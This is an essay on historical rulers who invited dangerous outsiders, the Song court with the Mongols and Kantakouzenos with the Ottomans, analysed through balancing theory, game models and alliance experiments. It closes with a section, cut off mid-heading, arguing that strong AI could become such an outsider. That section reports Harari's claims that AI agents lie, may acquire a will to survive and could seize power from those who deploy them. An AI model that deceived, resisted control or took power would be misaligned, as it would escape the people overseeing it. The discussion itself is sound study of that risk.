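Historians disagree about whether the Song court and John Kantakouzenos made an avoidable mistake. Some think the leaders knew enough to see the danger and misjudged it because of old hatreds or divisions at home. Others think the mistake looks obvious only because we know what happened next. They argue that the danger was much less clear at the time, and also that the outsider would have come without an invitation. Either claim could be true without the other. A ruler might foolishly invite an enemy who was about to arrive anyway, or make a sensible guess that brought ruin he would otherwise have avoided.

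### Revenge, lost land and divided courts

In *Old Illusions and New Realities*, his chapter on Song foreign policy from 1217 to 1234, Charles Peterson argues that the Song court misjudged when it helped destroy the Jin. He describes a court so burdened by the wish to avenge the defeat of 1127 and recover the north that the decision seems almost irrational. He finds its policy towards the Mongols even less consistent.

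The chapter appears in *China Among Equals* (reissued in 2023), whose editor, Morris Rossabi, instead presents Song officials as realists who knew that the dynasty was weak and dealt with foreign states as equals. Both descriptions may be right about different years. Early in 1214, Zhen Dexiu and Qiao Xingjian were both prepared to help a weakened Jin survive, even though Jin had captured the Song capital in 1127. Peterson therefore needs to explain how the court moved from that position to the alliance of 1233.

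Yu and Zhang suggest that the officials who wanted to keep paying the Jin were easy to portray as cowards because they argued only that a break was dangerous for the moment. They had much the same Neo-Confucian education as their opponents and never disputed that the dynasty ought to take revenge. Students from the imperial academy gathered at a palace gate and demanded Qiao's execution.

The Jin invasion of 1217 showed that Zhen's side had been wrong to predict the Jin's imminent collapse. The chancellor, Shi Miyuan, dismissed several of the officials who had opposed the payments, and in 1219 he still had nearly two million bolts of silk in store, apparently to pay the Jin. But he could not get the court to accept peace. That year 273 students called for the execution of Hu Ju, a minister who favoured it, and the scholar Yuan Xie tried to hit Hu at a court audience.

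This supports Peterson's argument, because the court kept to a policy after events had disproved the forecast behind it. But Cui Yuzhi, a respected frontier official who belonged to neither party, had a reason other than revenge for refusing three times to open peace talks. He said that the Jin had the upper hand and would humiliate the Song if they negotiated then.

The hope of quick gains also encouraged the court to act. The official Wang Mai summed up the argument in a 1235 examination essay, published in chinese-empires.eu's *Chinese Political Culture in Translation*. People were saying that the Jin were finished, that the lost territory should be recovered, and that heaven had sent an opportunity nobody should waste. Wang disagreed. The Mongols regarded the three old capitals, which the Song considered their own, as the home of an enemy they had beaten. He also reckoned that an attacker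 needed ten times his enemy's strength, while a defender could hold off a force ten times his own. But Wang was writing a year after the disastrous march on Luoyang, when the danger was much easier to see.

A third explanation is that the clearest warnings came from people who stood to gain from them. The last Jin emperor told the Song that the Mongols would attack them next, but he was asking for grain and would have given the same warning whether or not he believed it. The Song therefore had little reason to trust his word, but they could check the facts he cited, such as the destruction of Western Xia. The Liao had been equally self-interested when they warned the Song about the Jurchens in 1122, and their warning had proved correct.

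### Underbalancing

Randall Schweller, who also wrote about bandwagoning by states that join a stronger power for gain, offers a more general theory of misjudgement. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, defines underbalancing as a state's failure to recognise a dangerous threat, its choice not to react, or its reacting in "paltry and imprudent ways". In his book of the same name, he argues that a state's response depends on four domestic conditions: whether its leaders agree about the threat, how united those leaders are, how united society is, and how vulnerable the government is. He tests the theory on Britain and France between the world wars, France from 1877 to 1913, and Paraguay's war against its neighbours in the 1860s.

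Byzantium in the 1340s fits the description well. It had a child emperor and two rival governments, which could hardly organise a joint defence against the Turks while they were fighting each other. But the theory explains only why they failed to unite against the Turks, not why they brought Turkish armies into Thrace.

The Song court is harder to classify because historians disagree about how serious its quarrel was. Yu and Zhang describe a quarrel so bitter that in 1217 Zhao Fang, who commanded the central frontier, could not find out whether the government wanted peace or war, and decided for himself to fight. Cheng Cheng-liang thinks the quarrel over payments never became a serious political struggle, because Shi kept control of the debate and backed Zhen in a dispute with another official as late as 1216.

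Fang (2014), in *A Missing Chance of Turnaround*, traces the real break to 1224, when the emperor Ningzong died and Shi put his own candidate on the throne. The next year, rebels tried to enthrone the prince Shi had passed over, and Shi forced the prince to die. When Zhen and another prominent scholar, Wei Liaoweng, protested, Shi's allies drove them from court. Zhen had predicted in 1211 that the Mongols would propose a joint attack on the Jin, but when they did, he was no longer at court to argue against it.

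Frontier officials also pursued their own foreign policy to some extent. Jia She, who was in charge of the eastern part of the border, promoted contacts with the Mongols. In *賈涉事功述評*, a reassessment of Jia's career, Huang Kuan-chung (2002) finds that Jia's methods did not match the court's decisions and that he lacked support.

These divisions help explain the drift in Song policy during the 1210s and 1220s, but they explain the decision of 1233 less well. Schweller's theory is mainly about states that do too little because their leaders disagree, whereas by 1233 most of the Song court agreed on what to do, and it acted quickly.

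By the definition Stangler quotes in a review of *Unanswered Threats*, a state underbalances only if the aggressor is "unappeasable" and the state's own efforts are essential to stopping it. A government cannot be sure of either condition beforehand. If nothing the Song did could have stopped the Mongols, they did not underbalance, however badly they handled the debate. Stangler also remarks that threatening states are usually easy to identify with hindsight.

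### How the danger looked at the time

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable once we know it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some of them how it ended, giving different groups different endings. When he asked how likely each ending had been, people tended to give a higher probability to the one he had told them, even when it was false. Readers who know that the Song dynasty fell to the Mongols in 1279 may similarly overestimate how easily its court could have foreseen the danger.

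Many people in the 1210s did underestimate the Mongols. Zhen complained in 1214 that colleagues called them petty barbarians on the rampage, with no ambition to conquer everything. He also accused frontier officials of telling the Song court what it wanted to hear, such as that the Mongols had agreed to peace or that the Jin court would soon go home. Wang Mai later alleged that Song commanders admitted to only a tenth of their losses. If these complaints were fair, the Song court had poor information about its own strength as well as its enemies'.

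Experience also made the Mongols look less alarming. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* notes that, from the Song point of view, the Khitans, Jurchens and Mongols had much in common. All three were tribal peoples and expert horsemen who had adopted parts of Chinese government. The Khitans had settled for annual payments, and so had the Jurchens after taking the north. No northern people had ever conquered all of southern China. An official in 1233 could reasonably have expected the Mongols to stay in the north and accept payments too.

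But others did see that the Mongols were different. Cheng Cheng-liang quotes Wei Liaoweng, who said the Mongols were breaking the Jin like rotten wood, and Yuan Xie, who said the court should worry about the Mongols rather than the Jin. Another official, Xu Yinglong, thought whoever replaced the Jin would be a worse enemy. Officials who saw the danger still disagreed about what to do. Yuan Xie wanted to stop paying the Jin, whereas Qiao wanted to continue because he feared the Mongols.

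Their other predictions were less impressive. Zheng Xingzhi, who opposed the payments, said the Jin were too close to collapse to dare make an enemy of the Song, but the Jin invaded in 1217. In 1216 Zhen asked how the Jin could survive with only a few prefectures in Henan, but they lasted until 1234. A fair test of whether people could foresee events must include these failures. Zhen's prediction about the joint attack looks prescient on its own, but he was badly wrong about how much time the Song had.

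Huang Gan, a leading Neo-Confucian, had publicly argued against the payments. After the Jin invaded, he wrote to Qiao that he had privately laughed at the scholars who wanted to end them. Yu and Zhang read the letter as a sign that Huang had come to regret the policy. Hindsight may also have changed his memory of what he had believed.

Later writers made the dynasty's fall look even more predictable. Fang's study of fate in accounts of the Song collapse finds that histories sold under Mongol rule often included omens and prophecies said to have foretold it. The official history, which contains the Korean king's warning about the Jurchens, dates from the 1340s. *論南宋在中國歷史上的地位* (He Zhongli, 2024), a defence of the Southern Song's place in history, criticises moralising scholarship since the seventeenth century for making the dynasty look weak and corrupt. Zhen's memorials are better evidence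 than most of this material, because he died in 1235 and could not have adjusted them to fit the conquest.

The Byzantine evidence is thinner. Experience up to 1347 suggested that Turkish soldiers did terrible damage and then went home. Umur of Aydin had kept no town in Thrace, and Orhan's men left when Kantakouzenos dismissed them. Anyone could see that the soldiers were enslaving villagers, but few in 1346 would have predicted an Ottoman capital at Adrianople.

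Kantakouzenos had one worrying precedent. Around 1310 a band of Turks who had fought alongside the Catalan Company, a troop of western mercenaries, seized a fort near Gallipoli and brought over reinforcements from Asia. They defeated one of the emperors and ravaged Thrace for about two years, until a Byzantine army with Serbian and Genoese help destroyed them. He could have learned from this either that a Turkish force might hold a fortress on the peninsula or that the empire could get rid of it.

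By 1352 Kantakouzenos had much less excuse for missing the danger. His later offer to buy back Tzympe suggests he understood the risk of leaving Ottoman troops there, but by the time he made it he was trying to undo the damage.

### Would the Mongols have come anyway?

Even a clear mistake may have made little difference. Suppose a ruler had a 90% chance of losing his land if he invited the outsider and an 80% chance if he didn't. Inviting the outsider would probably have ended in disaster, but it would have raised the risk by only ten percentage points. To judge how much harm an invitation did, we need to estimate what would have happened without it.

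If the Song had refused the Mongols in 1233, the Jin would probably have survived only a little longer. Their last emperor was already cornered in Caizhou, and the Mongols had shown in 1231 that they would cross Song territory without permission. Sending grain to Caizhou might have helped the Jin hold out a few months longer, but it might also have led the Mongols to attack the Song sooner.

After the Jin fell, the Mongols had a strong reason to turn south. Enomoto calls the Song the richest country in the world and the Mongols' main target once the Jin were gone. Cooperation had not protected two other neighbours for long. Western Xia submitted around 1210, later refused to send troops, and was destroyed in 1227. Korea helped the Mongols fight a Khitan force in 1219, but the Mongols invaded it in 1231, after one of their envoys was murdered. The Uighurs of Central Asia, who submitted early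 and kept supplying troops, did keep their own ruler. The Mongols might have spared the Song on the same terms, but the Song would have lost their independence.

Even He Zhongli, who thinks highly of the Southern Song, writes in *南宋略論*, a short survey of the dynasty, that it could not escape destruction by the Mongols. The length of the war makes this less certain. After Möngke died in 1259, for example, his brothers fought over the succession, and a better-prepared Song might have gained more from such delays. But this is a stronger argument against the march on Luoyang, which wasted men and supplies, than against the siege of Caizhou.

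Between 1214 and 1217, the Song had a better chance of keeping the Jin alive. Yu and Zhang dispute the usual view that the Jin invaded in 1217 to replace land lost to the Mongols. They cite records in which the Jin emperor, in front of a Song envoy, rejected a minister's proposal to expand southwards, and later said he had never coveted Song land and wanted only peace. They think he fought mainly for the annual payments.

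If they are right, the Song could have avoided seven years of war by continuing to pay. The timing would have been good, because Genghis Khan took his main army to Central Asia in 1219 and stayed away until 1225. The Jin spent most of those years fighting the Song. The Jin also badly needed silver and silk. Zhen claimed that tens of thousands in Jin paper money would hardly buy a meal.

Rulers often deny wanting the land they are invading, so the emperor's words are weak evidence. We also don't know that the Jin would have spent the money well. Yu and Zhang think nobody can tell whether supporting the Jin would have saved the Song. Still, refusing to pay the Jin in the 1210s may have harmed the Song more than joining the Mongols did in 1233.

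The earlier alliance with the Jurchens probably made little difference to the fate of the Liao either. The Jurchens captured Yanjing after two Song attacks failed. Without the alliance, they would still have become the Song's neighbours, but they would have known less about the Song army and had fewer broken promises to complain about. The Song court might have had a better chance of reaching a settlement before it lost the north.

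### Would the Ottomans have come anyway?

Turkish fleets had been raiding the European side of the Aegean long before 1352, and Orhan, who held the Asian shore of the Dardanelles, did not need Kantakouzenos's permission to attack Thrace. Vasilief thinks the Ottomans would have reached Europe without Kantakouzenos, and is probably right about raids and perhaps about settlement too.

Kantakouzenos could not have kept Turkish armies out of the civil war by refusing to hire them, because the regency wanted them too. Both sides would have had to refuse them or make peace with each other.

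No policy could have prevented the plague of 1347, which weakened the empire further, or the earthquake that emptied Gallipoli in 1354. Orhan's territory lay just across the strait, so his son Suleiman might have seized the town even if no Ottoman soldiers had been in Europe at the time.

But without the garrison already at Tzympe, he might have arrived too late to stop the Byzantines from returning and repairing the walls. The band of 1310 had held a fort nearby and still lost it, because the empire could assemble an army and find allies. In 1354 Kantakouzenos had few troops of his own, and Serbia and John V were his enemies. The civil wars had put him in that position at least as much as the invitation had.

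The invitation therefore probably sped up the Ottoman conquest more than it caused it, but the timing could still have mattered. In 1402 the Central Asian conqueror Timur crushed the Ottoman army near Ankara and captured the sultan, whose sons then fought one another for about a decade. The Ottomans recovered partly because they held so much territory in Europe, and they might have held less if they had taken Gallipoli twenty years later.

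### Evidence that could settle the question

Misjudgement best explains why the Song refused to make peace with the Jin after 1217 and why Kantakouzenos called the Ottomans back in 1352. The desire for revenge that Peterson describes cannot be the general explanation, because Kantakouzenos had no old defeat by the regency to avenge. Much of our surprise that people expected the Mongols to stop, or the Turks to go home, comes from hindsight. But hindsight does not explain why leaders went ahead after specific warnings and bad experiences of their own.

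Dated warnings would help separate the two explanations if historians also collected the warnings that proved wrong. Historians can do this for the 1210s with the Song records. For Byzantium, a letter from the early 1340s predicting an Ottoman conquest of Thrace would be better evidence than the same prediction in Doukas, who wrote after Constantinople fell.

Estimates of strength made at the time would be just as useful. Cheng Bi's comparison of the Jin and the Song in 1215 shows an official weighing the danger carefully. A similar assessment from 1233 of how long Caizhou could hold out, and how many men the Mongols could then send south, would show whether the court had considered the risk. For Kantakouzenos, the equivalent would be an estimate from 1352 of how many men he could raise to expel a garrison that refused to leave.

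The best evidence on whether the outsiders would have come uninvited would be their own plans. According to the official history of the Mongol dynasty in China, the dying Genghis Khan advised his generals in 1227 to reach the Jin through Song territory, because the Song hated the Jin and would surely let them pass. This suggests that the Mongols knew the Song wanted revenge and meant to use that, but it does not show that they had already decided to conquer the Song. The surviving Ottoman narratives date from about 1400 onwards. In a well-known version, Suleiman's men cross the strait on rafts and surprise Tzympe at night, with no mention of an invitation from Kantakouzenos. Its author had good reason to prefer a story of daring conquest to one in which the Ottomans first entered the fortress as hired troops.

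## The view that inviting the outsider was a reasonable choice for those who made it

A ruler could see the danger of inviting an outsider and still do it because every alternative looked worse. Three arguments support this view. A ruler has to survive his local rival before the outsider can harm him. Rivals struggle to unite against the outsider because neither can rely on the other's promises. And the ruler who makes the decision may save himself, or even gain, while his country bears the loss.

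### The nearer danger

By the winter of 1342–43 most of John Kantakouzenos's army had deserted him, and his wife was holding Didymoteichon, his base in Thrace, without him. The regency might take the town within months, while a Turkish conquest of Thrace was a more distant possibility. If Kantakouzenos lost the civil war, what the Turks did afterwards would hardly matter to him.

By this reasoning, a ruler who cares only about the length of his reign can be right to invite an outsider who is certain to overthrow him. As a rough example, suppose he has a 20% chance of surviving a civil war alone, and would then reign for another 20 years. On average, he can expect four more years. With an outsider's help, his chance of surviving rises to 90%, but the outsider is certain to overthrow him after eight years, about as long as Kantakouzenos reigned in Constantinople. He can then expect just over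 seven years.

Modern governments have made similar choices. Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, give the example of the Ottoman Empire, which allied with Russia in 1833 because an Egyptian army was advancing on it. The two empires had fought at least ten wars and would fight three more by 1914. In the 1980s Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their smaller neighbours feared both Iran and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. They paid for Saddam's war against Iran and let him use their territory for attacks. They also allied with one another and moved closer to the United States, in case he turned on them. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove him out the next year.

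Niou and Zeigler also use a mathematical model to ask whether a dangerous ally can be worth having. Three players have resources worth 1 in total, and each decides how much to spend on arms. The winner takes whatever the losers did not spend. If the players are equal and fight separately, each can expect to end up with 0.11. If two of them form an alliance and do not fear each other, they hold two-thirds of the resources but win only 44% of the time, because each leaves some of the fighting to its partner. The allies can expect about 0.12 each, while their opponent can expect 0.31.

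When the allies do fear each other, each arms more heavily to protect itself from its partner, and the alliance wins more often. A dangerous ally may therefore be more useful in a war than a friendly one. But Niou and Zeigler add that such alliances are less stable, and that it is generally better "to bandwagon with friends but to balance with enemies". On this advice, a ruler can join a stronger power he trusts, but should side with the weaker power if he distrusts both. Kantakouzenos in 1346 and the Song in 1233 sided with the stronger power despite distrusting both.

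Rulers who were already losing to a nearer enemy had good reason to invite an outsider. Shawar had lost his office when he went to Nur al-Din for help, and al-Mu'tamid of Seville had just seen Alfonso VI take Toledo. Al-Mu'tamid reportedly said he would rather herd camels than pigs, which suggests that if he had to lose, he preferred to lose to the Almoravids.

The argument that the inviters had no choice does not apply to the Song. Neither the Liao in 1118 nor the Jin in 1233 was about to destroy them, so they could have waited.

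### Why the rivals did not unite

A ruler who feared both his rival and the outsider could have made peace with the rival and faced the outsider alongside him. James Fearon's and Robert Powell's work on commitment problems explains both why an inviter cannot rely on the outsider's promises and why two rivals find it hard to rely on each other's.

A side that is weak now but expects to recover can try to avoid war by promising its enemy a share of future gains. Powell shows that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the weaker side will certainly want to break that promise once it recovers, so the stronger side fights while it is still stronger.

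The Byzantine civil war began with a problem of this sort. In the autumn of 1341 Kantakouzenos commanded the army, while the regency held the capital and the child emperor. The regency could not have felt safe while he kept his soldiers, but if he had dismissed them in return for a promise of safety, nothing would have stopped the regency from arresting him and his followers.

The settlement of 1347 had the same weakness. John V was about fifteen and would soon be old enough to lead his own supporters. Neither he nor Kantakouzenos could guarantee his own future conduct once the balance of power between them changed, and by 1352 they were at war. Powell describes how factions within a country can fight because they cannot commit to a division of power, even though a united country in the same position would stay at peace.

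Giving a rival land or money may not settle the conflict, because the rival can use both in the next war. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to help defend Leningrad. The Finns thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the refusal led to a war that both governments would rather have avoided. Song officials faced a similar problem with the annual payments to the Jin, who could have used the money against the Song instead of the Mongols.

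People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain by punishing anyone who breaks it. In Fearon's example of two gunslingers, this doesn't work, because a man who wrongly trusts the other will be shot in the back and can't retaliate. Rival rulers can face the same problem when one of them could invite an outsider, because the ruler who gets the foreign army may win the war before his rival can find an army of his own.

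Unity was difficult for these reasons, but rivals did sometimes unite against an outsider. Mao Zedong and Chiang Kai-shek suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The Sicilian cities made peace in 424 BC after Hermocrates urged them to, and kept the Athenians out for several years.

Fearon himself doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war on its own. Europe's leaders believed in 1914 that attacking first gave a large advantage, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a large first-strike advantage usually makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer settlements would stop both sides from attacking. Turkish soldiers probably affected Byzantine politics in this way. They were available long before 1341, and the war began over who should govern for a child emperor. Once it began, each side had to worry that the other would hire the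 Turks.

### What the ruler gained and what the country lost

Fearon distinguishes three explanations of war. Leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, or they may be acting sensibly on behalf of the whole state. He considers the second explanation very important in practice, but analyses only the third and treats each state as if it were one person. That simplification leaves out much of what happened in Byzantium, where the people who invited the Turks were not the people the Turks enslaved.

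According to Doukas, when the regency bid for Orhan's army, it let his men sell any of Kantakouzenos's subjects they captured. A government with an empty treasury could therefore hire an army by offering captives instead of money. This must have made the bidding easier, because the villagers of Thrace, who suffered much of the harm, had no say in it.

Kantakouzenos did better than his country. He lived for almost thirty years after his abdication, and his daughter Helena remained married to John V, so his descendants stayed in the imperial family. If he had surrendered to Apokaukos in 1342, he could reasonably have expected prison or death.

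In other cases the harm fell on a later generation. Lizong, the Song emperor whose court agreed to the joint attack on Caizhou, died on the throne in 1264, twelve years before the Mongols took his capital. An official who expected to hold office for ten years had little personal reason to worry about what the Mongols might do in forty years.

But many rulers who invited outsiders suffered for it. Huizong died a prisoner of the Jurchens, and al-Mu'tamid, Shawar and Ludovico Sforza fared no better. A selfish ruler who considered these outcomes carefully would have been cautious. Self-interest explains an invitation best in a civil war, where defeat by the local rival would ruin the ruler but make much less difference to most of his subjects. For example, if neither side had brought in the Turks, a farmer in Thrace would have had a Greek emperor whichever side won.

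### Two rivals and one outsider

Two sensible rulers can both invite an outsider that neither wants. Suppose two equally strong rulers are at war and only one outsider is available. If neither invites it, each has a 50% chance of surviving.

If only one side invites the outsider, that side beats its rival with probability 0.9. The outsider then destroys the inviter with probability r, so the inviter survives with probability 0.9(1 − r). The side without help wins the war with probability 0.1. If we suppose that half of those times it is too weak to resist the outsider, it survives with probability 0.05.

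If both bid for the outsider, each has an even chance of getting it. Each then survives with probability

½ × 0.9(1 − r) + ½ × 0.05.

If r = 0.4, the outsider turns on a victorious inviter four times in ten. A ruler who invites alone then survives with probability 0.54, compared with 0.5 if neither ruler invites. If his rival invites, he survives with probability 0.295 by inviting too and 0.05 by holding back. He therefore does better by inviting whatever his rival does. His rival can make the same calculation, so both invite, and each survives with probability 0.295 instead of 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected.

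The country does even worse than the rulers. If neither side invites the outsider, one of them is certain to survive, and the country remains under one of its own rulers. At r = 0.4, if either side invites, there is a 41% chance that neither survives and the country falls under foreign rule. A ruler who invites alone creates that risk while raising his own chance of survival by only four percentage points. If his rival is certain to invite, however, his own invitation adds nothing to the risk and affects only who gets the outsider's help. Kantakouzenos's claim that the regency turned to foreigners first, if true, is therefore a stronger defence than it may appear.

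Dividing the country would not solve the problem either. If the rulers care about how much of the country they can expect to hold, then at r = 0.4 each needs at least 54% of it to be content without the outsider, so together they would need at least 108%. Fearon reaches a similar result for states that gain by attacking first. If the gain is large compared with the losses from fighting, both sides would prefer many possible treaties to war, but whichever treaty they chose, at least one side would have a reason to break it.

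The game changes when the outsider becomes more dangerous. Inviting alone is worse than mutual restraint if 0.9(1 − r) is less than 0.5, which is true when r is above about 0.44. Each ruler should then hold back if he is sure that his rival will, which makes this an assurance game.

Knowing the danger still does not guarantee a good result. At r = 0.5, a ruler who invites the outsider alone has a 45% chance of survival, so he would prefer that neither ruler invite. But if he expects his rival to invite, he should invite too, because that raises his chance of survival from 5% to 25%. Both rulers could therefore keep inviting without either making a mistake, and this remains true until r reaches about 0.94.

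The table gives the results for several values of r. The last column shows how sure a ruler must be that his rival will hold back before it makes sense for him to do the same.

| Chance that the outsider destroys a victorious inviter (r) | Survival if he invites alone | Survival if both bid | How sure he must be of his rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.385 | No degree of certainty is enough |
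| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.295 | No degree of certainty is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 5% |

Each ruler also has to consider what the other believes. Suppose both know that r is 0.5, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other believes it is only 0.4. A ruler who believes it is 0.4 will invite the outsider whatever his rival does. Each can therefore be at most 70% sure that the other will hold back, which is less than the 80% he needs. Both invite the outsider, although both understand the danger and would rather not have done so. A private warning to one court might not have changed anything, because the ruler would still not know whether his rival had heard and believed it.

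Talking may not be enough to solve this second game, though Fearon thinks rivals should find it easy to do so, since both want the same result. At r = 0.5, a rival's restraint raises a ruler's chance of survival from 0.05 to 0.5 if the ruler also refrains, and from 0.25 to 0.45 if he invites the outsider. A ruler who is secretly negotiating with the outsider therefore has as much reason to promise restraint as a sincere one, so his rival learns little from the promise. A measure the rival can check, such as a shared guard on the harbour where the outsider would land, would be more convincing.

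In a prisoner's dilemma, a ruler gains by inviting the outsider even if he trusts his rival not to, so restraint has to be enforced. In an assurance game, good evidence that the rival will hold back can be enough. It therefore matters which game the race to build advanced AI resembles.

Given what they believed in 1346, Kantakouzenos and the regency were probably in a prisoner's dilemma. Turkish armies had usually gone home after a campaign, so a reasonable person could have put r well below 0.44. The example is less helpful to Kantakouzenos in 1352, because by then he had more reason to fear the Ottomans and had already brought Turkish troops to help his son Matthew when John V turned to the Serbs and Bulgarians. The example fits the Song badly. The Liao could not have hired the Jurchens who were destroying them, and the Jin could not have hired the Mongols, so the Song were not competing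 with the Liao or the Jin for the outsider's help.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the rivals must fight until one of them is destroyed. If they could make a peace that gave each an 80% chance of survival, inviting the outsider would be worse than peace whenever r was above about 0.11. The case for inviting therefore depends heavily on how likely the rivals are to make peace and keep it.

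It also assumes that the two rivals are equally strong. A ruler with only a 20% chance of winning alone would gain by inviting the outsider, even against a rival who held back, unless r was above about 0.78. Restraint is most likely to break down when one side starts losing. Egesta, for example, was losing a war against its neighbour Selinus when it asked Athens for help, a few years after the Sicilian cities had made peace.

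The rivals in the example play only once, so neither can punish the other later. Suppose instead that they compete every year for border districts, that losing one is not fatal, and that one invitation leads both to invite every year afterwards. The numbers in the example now stand for the share of the districts each can expect to win. At r = 0.4, a ruler who breaks the agreement gains 0.04 in the first year and loses 0.205 in every later year. He should keep the agreement as long as next year matters to him at least 16% as much as this one. Repetition can therefore help a great deal when the stakes are small, but it cannot help a ruler who would lose his throne the first time he was betrayed.

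Real inviters can also leave the rival alive as a counterweight. Suppose that making peace with a beaten rival reduces the danger posed by the outsider from 50% to 20%. The inviter's chance of surviving both threats rises from 45% to 72%, and his rival may survive as well. The Americans benefited this way from Britain's survival. But the inviter has to trust the rival he has just beaten, which brings back the problem that made him call in the outsider.

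Finally, an inviter can limit the outsider's foothold by keeping foreign troops out of fortresses or controlling the ships that carry them. This makes any given invitation safer but also makes inviting more attractive, so a small precaution can leave both rivals worse off. For example, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.4 turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Without the precaution, two rivals who trusted each other would hold back, and each would survive half the time. With it, both invite, and each survives less than 30% of the time.

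### Experiments with allies who must later share a prize

Economists have studied a related problem in which two players join forces against a third and may then have to fight each other for the prize. In the usual version, each player spends money and wins with a probability equal to his share of the total spending. If three players compete separately for a prize worth 450 tokens, each should spend 100 and can expect a profit of 50.

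An alliance does not improve on this. If two players agree to split the prize equally, they should spend 50 between them while their opponent spends 100, and each ally still expects a profit of 50. If the allies will have to fight each other for the prize afterwards, the prize is worth less to them, so they should spend 18 between them while their opponent spends 72. Each ally's expected profit then falls to 13.5.

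On these figures, nobody should join an ally he expects to fight. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, show that an alliance can become worthwhile if the limit on what each player can spend is neither too high nor too low. This makes the theory more relevant to rulers like Kantakouzenos, who could not simply raise more troops of their own.

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) tested the theory in a laboratory in Munich. In a 2010 version of the study, 240 students played 12 rounds for real money. In each round of the main treatments, two allies and a single opponent chose how much to spend, and a wheel of fortune on the screen picked the winner. In one treatment, victorious allies split the prize equally, and in another they fought each other for all of it in a second contest. In a separate treatment, pairs of students who had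 not been allies fought the same second contest.

The results differed between the two versions of the study. In 2010 Ke and colleagues found that the allies together spent about as much as their opponent, far more than the theory predicted, and did not spend significantly less when they knew they would fight each other afterward. Former allies also fought about as hard as strangers. In the published version, Ke and colleagues report that former allies fought harder than strangers, and that expecting this reduced what they spent against their common enemy. The Max Planck Society's summary, *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), puts the allies' joint spending at only half their opponent's, even when they knew they would share the prize peacefully. Neither version gives evidence that fighting side by side made former allies gentler with each other,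 but the size of the other effects is uncertain.

A second experiment let the winning allies choose whether to fight each other. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) had 282 students play 24 rounds each. After a victory, each ally voted to split the prize or fight for it, and one vote to fight was nearly always enough. Fights followed 24% of alliance victories when the split on offer was equal, and 54.5% when it was 70–30.

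Most of these fights made no financial sense. The ally with the smaller share would have received 135 tokens by accepting it. Players who fought spent 165 tokens each on average, so with an even chance of winning 450 they could expect a net gain of only 60. Allies were more likely to choose a fight if they had spent more than their partner against the common enemy. Some may have felt they had earned a larger share, or wanted to punish their partner for contributing less.

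Promises to share the prize did little to stop allies from fighting each other over it. In one treatment, each ally had to announce before the first contest whether he meant to split the prize or fight, though he could change his mind later. Nearly nine in ten announced a split, but about a quarter of victorious alliances still fought, much the same as without announcements. However, players spent about 30 tokens less against the common enemy when their partner had announced that he would fight.

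These results give some support to Fearon's and Powell's view that promises nobody can enforce do little to keep the peace. They also show that most allies with equal shares did not turn on each other, even though either could easily have started a fight. But the students did not choose their allies, and the partners were equally strong. A ruler who invites a stronger outsider has a harder problem, because the outsider can expect to win most of the second contest.

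The experiments also raise doubts about Niou and Zeigler's prediction that allies who fear each other will fight harder against their common enemy. When the prize would be split unequally and fights were more likely, allies in the second experiment each spent about 17 tokens less in the first contest. Part of the difference probably comes from how the contests worked. In the laboratory, whatever a player spent against the common enemy was gone before he faced his ally, while in Niou and Zeigler's model an ally that contributes more to the war gets a larger share of the spoils. The model is closer to what happened in Thrace, where the men who beat Kantakouzenos's enemies in 1352 were still in Tzympe after the fighting.

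## The case that strong AI is such an outsider

The outsiders in the historical cases were rulers and commanders with soldiers. Yuval Noah Harari and Daniel Kokotajlo have argued that an AI system could take the same role, starting as one side's helper and ending up in charge. Harari used the example of Vortigern and the Saxons, while Kokotajlo used Cortés and two other conquerors.

### Harari at Davos

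Harari gave a talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026 and then discussed it with the neuroscientist Irene Tracey. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he calls the Vortigern story "part myth, part history", which is fair given how little evidence there is for it. In his version, Saxon mercenaries win Vortigern's war for him, notice that the country is rich and its people weak and disunited, and take it for themselves.

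Harari said that people understand this danger with human mercenaries, who have minds of their own and might rebel, but "We don't get it with AIs." World leaders expect AI to fight their wars, he said, and the idea that it could take power from them "doesn't really cross their minds".

The story applies to AI only if AI can act for itself, and Harari had argued earlier in the talk that it can. He compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or kill someone, a decision a person makes with an ordinary knife. He added that AI agents had already learned to lie and could acquire a will to survive, though he didn't cite a particular study.

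He also described a danger that doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own. He compared AI systems to immigrants and warned that they would probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China, not to the country that admitted them. A system that obeyed a foreign supplier would be an auxiliary in Machiavelli's sense. This is a serious worry for a small country that buys its AI abroad, but less so for the American and Chinese governments or the companies that build the systems.

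Harari mainly asked his audience whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property, bring lawsuits and run companies. That would give AI a foothold in law. He also imagined AIs creating a financial system that no human could understand. People would then be like horses, which can see someone trading them for gold coins but don't know what money is. A government in that position could hardly take back control of its economy, because it wouldn't know what to change.

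Some of the people in charge have thought of the danger, contrary to what Harari suggested. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports a warning from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, that if AI systems came to improve themselves, rare cases of misalignment could become "more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". That awareness makes the comparison with the historical inviters closer, because the Song court and Kantakouzenos had also heard about the danger before they went ahead.

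### Kokotajlo's conquistadors

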